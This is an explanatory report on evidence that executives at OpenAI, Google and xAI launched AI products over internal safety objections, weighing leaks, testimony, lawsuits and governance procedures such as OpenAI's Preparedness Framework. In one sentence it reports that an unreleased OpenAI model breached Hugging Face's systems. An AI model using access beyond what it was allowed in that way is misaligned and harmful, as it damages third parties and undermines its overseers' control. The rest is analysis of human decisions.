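# Evidence of overruled safety objections at AI companies: leaks, testimony and lawsuits

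## What has to be shown, and how to judge a source

A safety objection is a statement by someone inside a company that an AI model or feature should not launch yet, or not in its planned form, because of a risk. Since 2023, former employees, former board members, anonymous sources and people suing AI companies have alleged that executives launched products over such objections. Most of the allegations concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and three episodes recur: an early test of its model GPT-4 in India, the release of GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 and the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI disputes parts of these accounts. Little of the evidence is official, and most is press reports, interviews, court filings and testimony, along with a few internal documents. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in what they can establish.

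### How a company decides to launch a model

A large AI company usually decides whether to launch a model in three steps. Staff test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An internal group reviews the results and recommends launching, waiting or changing something. Then an executive decides. Employees can object at any step, and who hears the objection depends on when they raise it.

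OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests models for catastrophic risks before release. Under this procedure, staff run automated tests on every covered model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, or asks for deeper tests, such as having experts try to misuse the model. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists how severe harm could occur, the protection against each route to harm and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend launch, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

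The recommendation is not binding. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair. It can also decide without the group, since the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", as OpenAI puts it. The board of directors may reverse a decision. An executive who rejects the SAG's advice is therefore acting within the procedure, and evidence of the rejection would not prove that anyone broke a rule.

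The "filibuster" clause comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI adopted the first version, which created the SAG, on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. That was a few weeks after GPT-4 Turbo and five months before GPT-4o. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that executives would decide and the board could overturn them, so the basic division of power was already in place.

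The disputes over GPT-4 Turbo and the Indian test concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Microsoft described the board in a paper for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. The companies established its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or before a later deployment. For each review, teams documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, drawing where appropriate on outside evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The companies had used the process on several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft also ran its own safety review of finished products.

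An allegation that a launch bypassed the DSB therefore depends on whether the launch met the threshold for review. Microsoft's passage on the board also contains no rule for disagreements between the two companies, so it is unclear whether an unfavourable review would have been binding or only advisory.

At OpenAI, the SAG now does this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, requires a written justification of why a model's risks are acceptable, informed by the SAG's recommendations. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes the decision. Neither document mentions the DSB, so it is unclear from them whether the joint board still meets.

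Oversight lies with the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair and committed to briefing it on the safety evaluations of major releases. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter is one of the two who do not.

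The Preparedness Framework is changing. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it, after one unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and another, Astra, had come close to the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity. OpenAI has kept using the framework in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, says Astra is the first model to reach that level, called Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, includes a Preparedness Assessment. The question of safeguards also arises before the public launch, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats use inside the company as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring.

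The scope of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework affects what outsiders can learn from a dispute about it. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who complains that Preparedness tests were rushed is therefore raising a concern about protection against catastrophes, which doesn't amount to a warning that a chatbot might harm a single distressed user.

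The other is its paperwork. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, the group's decision and its reasoning, and lets employees request a summary. For major launches, it promises to publish the scope and results of the tests and its own reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. If leadership rejects a recommendation, a written record should exist, but outsiders will normally learn of it only when someone leaks it, testifies about it or hands it over in a lawsuit.

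### Overruled, sidelined and resolved objections

An objection is overruled when a decision-maker knows of it and decides against it. It is sidelined when nobody rules on it because someone skipped or shortened the review or left the objector out. It is resolved when it leads to a fix, a delay or a cancelled launch, or when its author withdraws it after new evidence.

A CEO who reads a negative recommendation from the SAG and launches anyway has overruled it. If the CEO launches before the group has met, a member who had already asked for a delay has been sidelined, even though nobody refused the request. These claims need different evidence, although in ordinary speech both count as ignoring safety staff. To show that an executive overruled someone, one needs to know what information the executive had received by the time of the decision. Evidence of sidelining comes from how the procedure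 was followed, including dates, attendance and whether a report is missing.

Many real cases will be mixed. A company may hold back one feature and launch the rest, which resolves part of an objection and overrules the remainder. Resolved objections are also hard to recognise from outside. For example, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had pulled the release of GPT-6.1. The company may have done so because an employee objected, or because of a bad test result that nobody needed to argue over.

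### Five claims in one sentence

People who say that a company overruled its safety staff before a harmful launch are usually making five claims at once:

1. Someone inside the company raised an objection.
2. The person who decided on the launch knew of it.
3. That person decided against it.
4. The reason was commercial, such as revenue or a rival's launch date.
5. The harm that followed was the harm the objector had warned of.

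An invented case shows how much these can differ. A company plans to release a voice assistant on 10 March. On 3 March an engineer writes to her manager that the launch should wait, because fraudsters could use the assistant to imitate their victims' relatives. The company launches on schedule. In June a user takes a dangerous dose of a medicine on the assistant's advice, and a newspaper prints the engineer's email under a headline about ignored warnings.

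The email is genuine, and the engineer wrote it before anyone knew what would happen, so it settles that she objected. It does not show that her manager passed her warning on. He may have, and the head of product may then have ordered a filter against imitated voices, which would make this a resolved objection. If the head of product rejected the warning, the reason may have been money, or a test on 8 March in which the assistant fooled nobody. The harm in June came from bad medical advice and had nothing to do with voices. The engineer would have written the same email whether or not the assistant gave that advice, so the email is no evidence that anyone had warned the company about it.

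The doubts also multiply. A reader who is certain of the email and gives each of the other four claims a 70 per cent chance, provided the claims before it hold, should give the whole story a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. The figures are made up, but uncertainty does compound in this way, and readers can easily miss it when they treat a single vivid document as proof of the entire account.

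Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A reply or meeting minutes can show that the decision-maker knew of the objection. Motive is probably the hardest to establish, since executives seldom write it down and often have several reasons at once. Assessing the harm means comparing the wording of the objection with what happened, and asking whether the change the objector wanted would have prevented it. What happened may match the warning even if no decision-maker ever heard it, in which case the company's procedures failed seriously but nobody overruled the objection.

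### Testing an account

The most useful thing to know about a source is what they saw or heard themselves. Someone who sat in the meeting or received the message can give a first-hand account. Anyone else is repeating what another person told them, and each retelling can introduce errors. The same witness may do both. For example, an employee who reports "my boss told me the lawyers had approved it" knows first-hand what the boss said, but not what the lawyers did.

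The date of a source's account matters nearly as much. People who know how a launch turned out may remember a warning as clearer than it was, and the executive who received it may remember it as vaguer. A message written the week before the launch is free of the hindsight that affects even an honest speaker in an interview two years later.

Sources also have something to gain or lose. A plaintiff wants damages, a spokesperson protects an employer, a former executive may run a competitor, and a current employee may be risking a job. These interests don't make a statement false, but an admission that hurts the speaker's side deserves more credit than a statement that helps it.

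Sources also differ in what they risk by lying. A witness under oath can be prosecuted for perjury, while an anonymous source risks little beyond the trust of one journalist, although the newspaper's reputation is also at stake. But an oath doesn't prevent honest errors of memory, so sworn evidence must still be judged by the remaining tests.

A vague account such as "Management never listened" is hard to believe because no evidence could contradict it. Calendars, message logs and other people in the room could all contradict an account that gives a date and a name, such as "On 3 March I told the head of product to wait." If the other side has a fair chance to refute such an account and does not, the account becomes more credible.

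This is one reason to check whether the accused has answered, and to read the answer closely. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web, repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The site had not asked OpenAI for comment first, and later conceded that it should have. A day after publication, it added OpenAI's reply that the team had not been disbanded and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI disputed the word "disbanded" but not the arrangement the Financial Times had described, in which senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects. Readers can rely on the description of that arrangement, but should leave open whether a Preparedness team still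 exists in any useful sense. Little can be concluded when a company doesn't answer, because companies often decline to comment on both true and false stories.

### Why three reports can count as one

Sources are independent if they did not get their information from each other or from a common origin. The Next Web's original article relied on the Financial Times, so the two count as one account of what happened at OpenAI. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted the Washington Post's investigation of the testing of GPT-4o, so those two also count as one source. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relies on The Verge for the testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about a model said to be exempt from safety-board review, so both articles depend on one witness.

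Three independent witnesses are stronger evidence than one witness quoted in three articles. Suppose a person is three times as likely to report an overruled objection if it happened as if it did not. One such report moves a reader from even odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Reports from three people who each witnessed the event, and whose errors are independent, move the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. If one person spoke to three reporters instead, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because all three articles would have appeared whether that person was right or wrong. A second newsroom adds evidence only if it does its own reporting, for example by seeing a document or finding another witness.

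A claim attributed to three people may rest on a single source. If three employees read the same message in a company chat, they know only what its author wrote. If they sat in the same meeting, each heard the exchange firsthand, though their memories may have converged if they have discussed it since. The usual newspaper phrase, "three people familiar with the matter", covers all these cases, and readers generally cannot tell which one applies.

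## Anonymous accounts in the press

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hurried safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. Other outlets repeated the story, and people suing OpenAI have since relied on it. It matters which source made each claim, because some were criticising the company and others were defending it.

### The hurried tests of GPT-4o

Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had already set. According to the full text in the Sun Journal, the three asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. One of them said that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The Post also wrote that testers had compressed the tests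 into a single week despite employees' complaints. It did not report how many of its sources described these complaints, or which executive heard them.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, also spoke anonymously. He confirmed that the tests had taken place within one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week had been enough to complete them. He said that in April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that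 the company had cut corners, though she conceded that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

The representative's account deserves the most weight because he took part in the planning and, as he was defending the process, had no obvious reason to invent a squeezed schedule. Readers can therefore accept the single week and the advisory group's limited time without relying on the three critics. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, although only he described it and he had an interest in making the preparations look careful. The party is weaker evidence because only one person reported it, and companies often plan celebrations before a product is finished.

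Retellings of the Post's story tend to omit that the hurried tests concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and that the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass them. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) omitted both points. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* mentioned the catastrophic risks but not the expectation of passing. The Post described dismay that OpenAI had treated its own safety procedure as an afterthought, but without these details a reader could easily conclude that staff had warned that GPT-4o was dangerous.

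A few months later, in the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) cited a source who said that safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them in the past, but this time she said that the date could not change. The Post's account had included no such request or refusal. The same source said that testing took nine days and that staff worked more than 20 hours a day. Other sources said that OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o on 13 May to upstage a Google conference the next day. OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. If the source is right about Murati, a senior executive knew of the safety teams' objection and rejected it. But the account of that exchange comes from one unnamed person, who may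 not have witnessed it.

The two articles also conflict on whether OpenAI had finished its safety tests by the launch. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the testing, although the safety team's preliminary assessment was that the model was safe. The preparedness representative had told the Post that the team completed its tests. Both accounts could be true if the team had run every test but nobody had checked all the results. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which describes the model's safety work, does not settle the matter. It reports that more than 100 outside testers tried to make successive versions of GPT-4o misbehave from early March to late June 2024, so safety testing as a whole lasted far longer than a week and continued after the launch. But this testing was separate from the Preparedness tests that the employees had complained about.

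### A risk score that rose after the launch

In 2024, the risks covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" on this risk and had promised not to release any model rated "high". According to Fortune's source, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold and told colleagues it might deserve a "high" rating.

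The Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of this timeline in September 2024. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* summarised that article as an account of rushed launches and inadequate testing. Fortune's reporters wrote that they had independently confirmed aspects of the timeline with multiple sources, but they did not specify which aspects, so it is unclear whether more than one person knew of the researcher's finding.

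OpenAI accepted that tests after the launch had produced higher ratings, but it blamed a flaw in the method and said the ratings did not reflect the model's actual risk. Only the test data could resolve this disagreement. Nobody could have overruled the finding on 13 May, because the researcher had not yet made it. At most, it could show that longer testing might have caught a problem before launch. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework addresses, so a similar result would no longer count against a launch under it. The change drew criticism in Fortune (2025).

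### Objections to o1

Fortune's article also contains the clearest anonymous claim of an overruled objection at OpenAI. It concerns o1, a model with stronger reasoning and mathematics than its predecessors, which the company released on 12 September 2024. A source said that many teams reporting to Murati were convinced that o1 was not ready, but that leadership overruled them. The source also said that Sam Altman, the CEO, wanted a quick release, largely to impress investors in a funding round. Weeks after the launch, a team was still refining the model's answers to make them more helpful and safer, work that OpenAI normally finishes before a release.

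Kahn and colleagues based their article on interviews with current and former employees and others familiar with OpenAI, all of whom feared breaching nondisclosure agreements. However, they cited only one source, and no document, for their report that the o1 objections were overruled. Some staff objected that the model was too inconsistent as well as not safe enough, and a model can be unreliable without being dangerous. OpenAI initially released only a less capable preview and a small version for mathematics and coding, which may have addressed some of the concerns.

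OpenAI replied with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said that the release had involved rigorous evaluations and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. The statement does not contradict the source, because staff could still have objected. Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder, wrote publicly of "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1", but a fight over computing power during development is not an objection to the launch. The claim about o1 therefore remains plausible but uncorroborated.

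### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people, all employees or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only two months into testing. For o3, a successor to o1, some testers had less than a week. The GPT-4 detail makes the complaint more serious because it suggests that a short test can miss a danger that a longer one would find.

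Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* repeated a remark by one person testing o3, who called the rush "reckless" and attributed it to demand for the model. A former member of the technical staff criticised OpenAI for testing earlier versions (checkpoints) instead of the final models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who spoke under his own name, questioned whether the company was keeping its promise to test customised versions of its models for misuse. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported OpenAI's reply that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

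These replies defend the shorter tests without denying them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, soon gave partial confirmation. It said publicly that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. This is a first-hand account from a named source, though it covers only one tester's experience.

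The story is good evidence of a change in practice but much weaker evidence that anyone overruled an objection. In their quoted remarks, the testers complain to a newspaper about the schedule, but they do not identify an executive they asked for more time or say what answer they got.

### Google's Bard

The strongest anonymous report of an overruled objection concerns Google. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Google had asked employees to try Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, shortly before launching it. In screenshots of an internal discussion, one tester wrote that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. In February 2023 another employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000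 people viewed.

People familiar with the matter said that in March Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk evaluation by members of her own team. They had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied under her own name that the decision had not been solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

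Gennai's answer confirms that reviewers had identified risks, that an analysis of them reached the people who decided, and that those people went ahead. It doesn't establish whether the leaders saw the reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready, or only a list of things that might go wrong. If they saw only a list, Gennai overruled the objection and the leaders never heard it in full. The limits on the launch may have addressed part of the reviewers' concern.

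Bloomberg also reported evidence of a commercial motive. After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. At a meeting that month, Gennai suggested that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. She said products would still need a full score on child safety, but 80 or 85 per cent on fairness might be enough for a launch. Her remarks were about Google's products in general, so they support a commercial motive in Bard's case but do not prove it. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had checked its new tools sufficiently and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg did not report that anyone had come to harm by following Bard's advice.

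### Adult mode, an objection that eventually prevailed

An account of an overruled objection can become outdated within weeks. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI briefed its wellbeing advisory board on this "adult mode" in January 2026 and that the members unanimously opposed it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. The company had already told them it would go ahead. Employees had separately warned of compulsive use and of users drifting towards increasingly extreme material.

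The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that rate would let about 12 million of them through. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gave an error rate of about 10 per cent of all users. That figure could also include adults mistaken for children, so it does not confirm the Journal's.

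By late March OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. It confirmed this to the Financial Times, as Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* noted, and said it would study the effects of such chats before deciding on a product. The advisers' objection had looked overruled in January, but the decision resolved it, at least for the time being. Their arguments may not have been decisive, however. Engineers had struggled to stop the models from producing illegal scenarios, and two people told the Financial Times that some investors thought the product would make too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

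Details of the dispute over OpenAI's adult mode came largely from leaks, although the company announces some retreats itself, as it did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In early January, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed adult mode, for reasons that remain contested. The company told her that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" in a statement in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. The timing alone does not show that OpenAI fired her for her opposition.

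### Grok's image tools

In most of these cases, outsiders saw no later harm that they could compare with the warning, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is an exception. Its chatbot Grok is built into Musk's social network X, and in December 2025 xAI gave X users easy access to Grok's image-editing tools. Users then used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million such images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

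*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok*, a 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. This warning closely matches what later happened. The reporters also learned that X normally found child abuse material by comparing images with a database of known ones, a method that would miss newly generated images.

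Hindsight may have affected these recollections, but one earlier report makes that less of a concern. Gold's January 2026 CNN article, *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, cited a report in the technology publication The Information that X staff feared the image tool could spread illegal or harmful images. Gold's wording suggests that this report dates from November, before the flood of images began.

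It is less clear who ignored the warnings. One source told Gold that staff had consistently raised concerns with Musk himself, but these were about inappropriate content from Grok in general. Another said that at a meeting shortly before the scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, and xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Some objections may therefore have been sidelined. One of the former employees who spoke to The Verge said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Because most of the sources are anonymous, readers cannot know how many of them spoke to all three newsrooms.

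xAI and Musk did not answer the Post's detailed questions, and CNN received an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies." Musk said publicly that he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. X later restricted the tools, though the Post found that users in the United States could still make revealing images of real people in the Grok app.

### How reporters check, and why insiders talk

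A reporter who grants anonymity normally knows who the source is, so the newsroom can judge things that readers cannot, such as whether the source attended a meeting they describe. The Associated Press, a news agency whose rules many newsrooms consult, permits anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion, is vital to the story, and is unavailable on the record. The source must be reliable and in a position to know, and a manager must approve. The agency also expects reporters to seek a second source in most cases.

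Some of this checking is visible in the published stories. For the xAI investigation, the Post obtained a waiver that warned staff about disturbing sexual content, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Fortune's reporters sought their own sources for what the Journal had already published. Most of the companies had a chance to reply. These checks don't guarantee that a source understood events correctly, because an editor who verifies that someone worked on the safety team may still have no way to check what an executive was thinking.

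Research offers little help in estimating how often such stories are wrong. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism scholar Scott Maier surveyed about 4,800 people cited in 14 American newspapers, who found errors in 61 per cent of the local news and feature stories. That figure includes small mistakes, and it may not apply to anonymous reports, because the method depends on contacting people the newspaper named. *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories* (2009), by Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson, studies anonymous sourcing directly, but it measures whether readers believe a story, not whether it is true.

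The cases above provide a rough substitute. OpenAI's representative confirmed the one-week test, Gennai confirmed that she had escalated a list of risks, METR partly confirmed the short tests of o3, and OpenAI acknowledged the higher persuasion scores and the end of adult mode. The account of o1 has no such confirmation. No company's reply disproved the central facts, although OpenAI and Google both contested what the facts meant. These are prominent stories from large newsrooms, so they are probably more reliable than anonymous reporting in general.

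People leak for different reasons, and anonymity usually hides which one applies. Some act from conscience. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details, which may reflect those agreements. Others may talk because they have lost an argument and have nowhere else to take it. Bloomberg reported that managers at Google had told safety staff not to obstruct new AI products, that new rules had curbed criticism on internal channels, and that ethics employees had come to think speaking up was futile.

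Rivalry may also distort anonymous accounts. Fortune described resentment between research and commercial teams at OpenAI, and suspicions about Murati's loyalty after Altman's brief removal in 2023. Someone on one side of such a conflict could describe a routine disagreement as a safety dispute, and readers who don't know the source's position can't allow for this. Companies use anonymity too. The preparedness representative defended OpenAI's tests without giving his name, and readers can't check the fallback plan he described any more easily than the party invitation described by the critics.

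### What these reports can establish

The table compares the reports with the five claims that make up a full account of a harmful launch that went ahead despite an objection. It leaves out the persuasion finding, which came too late to count as an objection to the launch.

| Case | Someone objected | The decision-maker knew | The decision-maker refused | The reason was commercial | The harm matched the warning |
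|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests | Yes, to the schedule | One source, on Murati | One source | Several sources; OpenAI denies it | Not shown |
| o1 | One source | Implied by one source | One source | One source | Not shown |
| Shorter tests, 2025 | Complaints to the press | Not shown | Not shown | Testers' view | Not shown |
| Bard | Yes, with documents | Yes, at least of the risks | Yes, with limits on the launch | Likely | Not shown |
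| Adult mode | Yes, staff and advisers | Yes | At first, then shelved | Partly | No launch |
| Grok images | Yes, several sources | One source, on Musk | Unclear | Likely | Close match |

Anonymous reports most often establish that somebody objected. Many people can witness an objection, it leaves messages behind, and companies seldom deny that staff disagreed. Fewer people see an executive receive and reject the objection, so evidence of that often depends on one source. Bard is the best-supported case because Gennai's reply supplied much of this evidence. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's replies confirmed the time pressure but not the plea to Murati.

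Claims about motive deserve the most caution. A source may know that Google's conference was a day after OpenAI's launch, and may have heard colleagues mention it, but still not know why an executive refused more time. Anonymous sources can also report what harm they warned about, but evidence of the harm that occurred has to come from elsewhere. In the Grok case, it came from the images, which anyone on X could see.

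## Former employees who speak under their own names

Readers can compare what named former employees say with the jobs they held and the dates they left. The dates matter because people often cite OpenAI's best-known critics about launches that happened after those critics left. Most of these critics describe how the company worked in general, and few describe a specific objection that an executive overruled.

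### What each leaver was placed to see

Jan Leike was the most senior safety researcher to criticise OpenAI publicly in 2024. He co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems that might be smarter than people. Editor & Publisher's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has taken a backseat* reports that his last day was Thursday 16 May, which was three days after GPT-4o launched. The next day he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities.

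None of Leike's widely quoted posts names a model, though their timing makes them easy to read as a protest against GPT-4o, and the Washington Post's article on the hurried tests, as reprinted in the Sun Journal, mentioned his resignation. In one post he called for more work on security, monitoring and preparedness for the next generation of models. William Saunders, whom Leike had managed, later told senators he took this to mean that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. Leike knew firsthand what his team had requested and received. He may also have known how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but he did not describe it.

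Some commentators have attributed more to Leike than he wrote. An article in Lawfare suggested that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously and added that Leike "has said as much". Leike had written that safety was losing out to products and that his team lacked computing power. He also urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture and told them he was counting on them, so he apparently didn't think the effort was hopeless.

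Saunders spent three years at OpenAI researching ways to understand and control AI systems. He resigned in February 2024, so he cannot have watched the final tests of GPT-4o or o1. That September he testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" when testing for dangerous capabilities, but did not say in which launches. His most specific claim was that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He could have seen these weaknesses himself, and OpenAI could check the claim against its own records.

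Under questioning, Saunders said that OpenAI often picked a release date and promised it to customers, and only then decided how much safety work to do, according to the transcript Hendrix published as *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2024). The Post had reported the same order of events for GPT-4o. Saunders had probably read that article by then, since it quoted him on "rushed and not very solid" safety work. But he had left OpenAI before GPT-4o came out, so anything he saw himself must have involved earlier releases, which suggests that the GPT-4o schedule was not a one-off.

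Altman had told the same subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and consults outside experts before releasing it. Both men could be right, because a company can test extensively and still stop testing to meet a launch date.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. His remark, which Kahn (2024) quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, gives his conclusion about the leadership but does not describe an event. He gave the New York Times a more specific account of the early test of GPT-4 in India, but he said that others had told him Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval.

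Two other safety specialists left OpenAI later that year. Steven Adler questioned OpenAI's testing in 2025, but he had left in November 2024 and so could not have watched the tests of o3. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, wrote in a farewell essay in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for it. His job gave him a wide view of the company, but his essay assessed the whole field and did not accuse anyone of overruling him.

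Former employees of Google and Meta testified alongside Saunders. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, said that companies usually left responsible-AI staff "out of the room" when they made critical decisions about a technology. David Evan Harris, who worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, said that both of his teams no longer existed. He recalled an acquaintance who avoided such teams because nobody can prove in a performance review that they prevented something. Mitchell agreed that safety work slowed promotion, which kept the people who did it out of senior posts.

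| Person | Role | Left | What they described | Seen, heard or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | His team's lack of computing power; safety losing out to products | First seen, second partly inferred |
| William Saunders | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | February 2024 | Weak protection against theft; launch dates set before safety work | First seen, second not stated |
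| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | Loss of trust in leaders; the GPT-4 test in India | First inferred, second heard |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, OpenAI | November 2024 | Possible gaps in tests of customised models | Inferred |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Laboratories unready for AGI | Inferred |
| Ryan Beiermeister | Executive, OpenAI | January 2026 | Her dismissal after she opposed adult mode | Seen |
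| Margaret Mitchell | AI ethics researcher, Google | 2021 | Safety staff absent from key decisions | Seen and heard |
| David Evan Harris | Responsible-AI staff, Meta | 2023 | Poor career prospects in safety work | Mostly heard |

Of these eight people, only Beiermeister is known to have opposed a particular launch before it happened. The details of her objection come from press reports, and her own published statement is about her dismissal. At the Senate hearing, only Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave examples of safeguards failing in a particular launch, and she drew them from public reporting.

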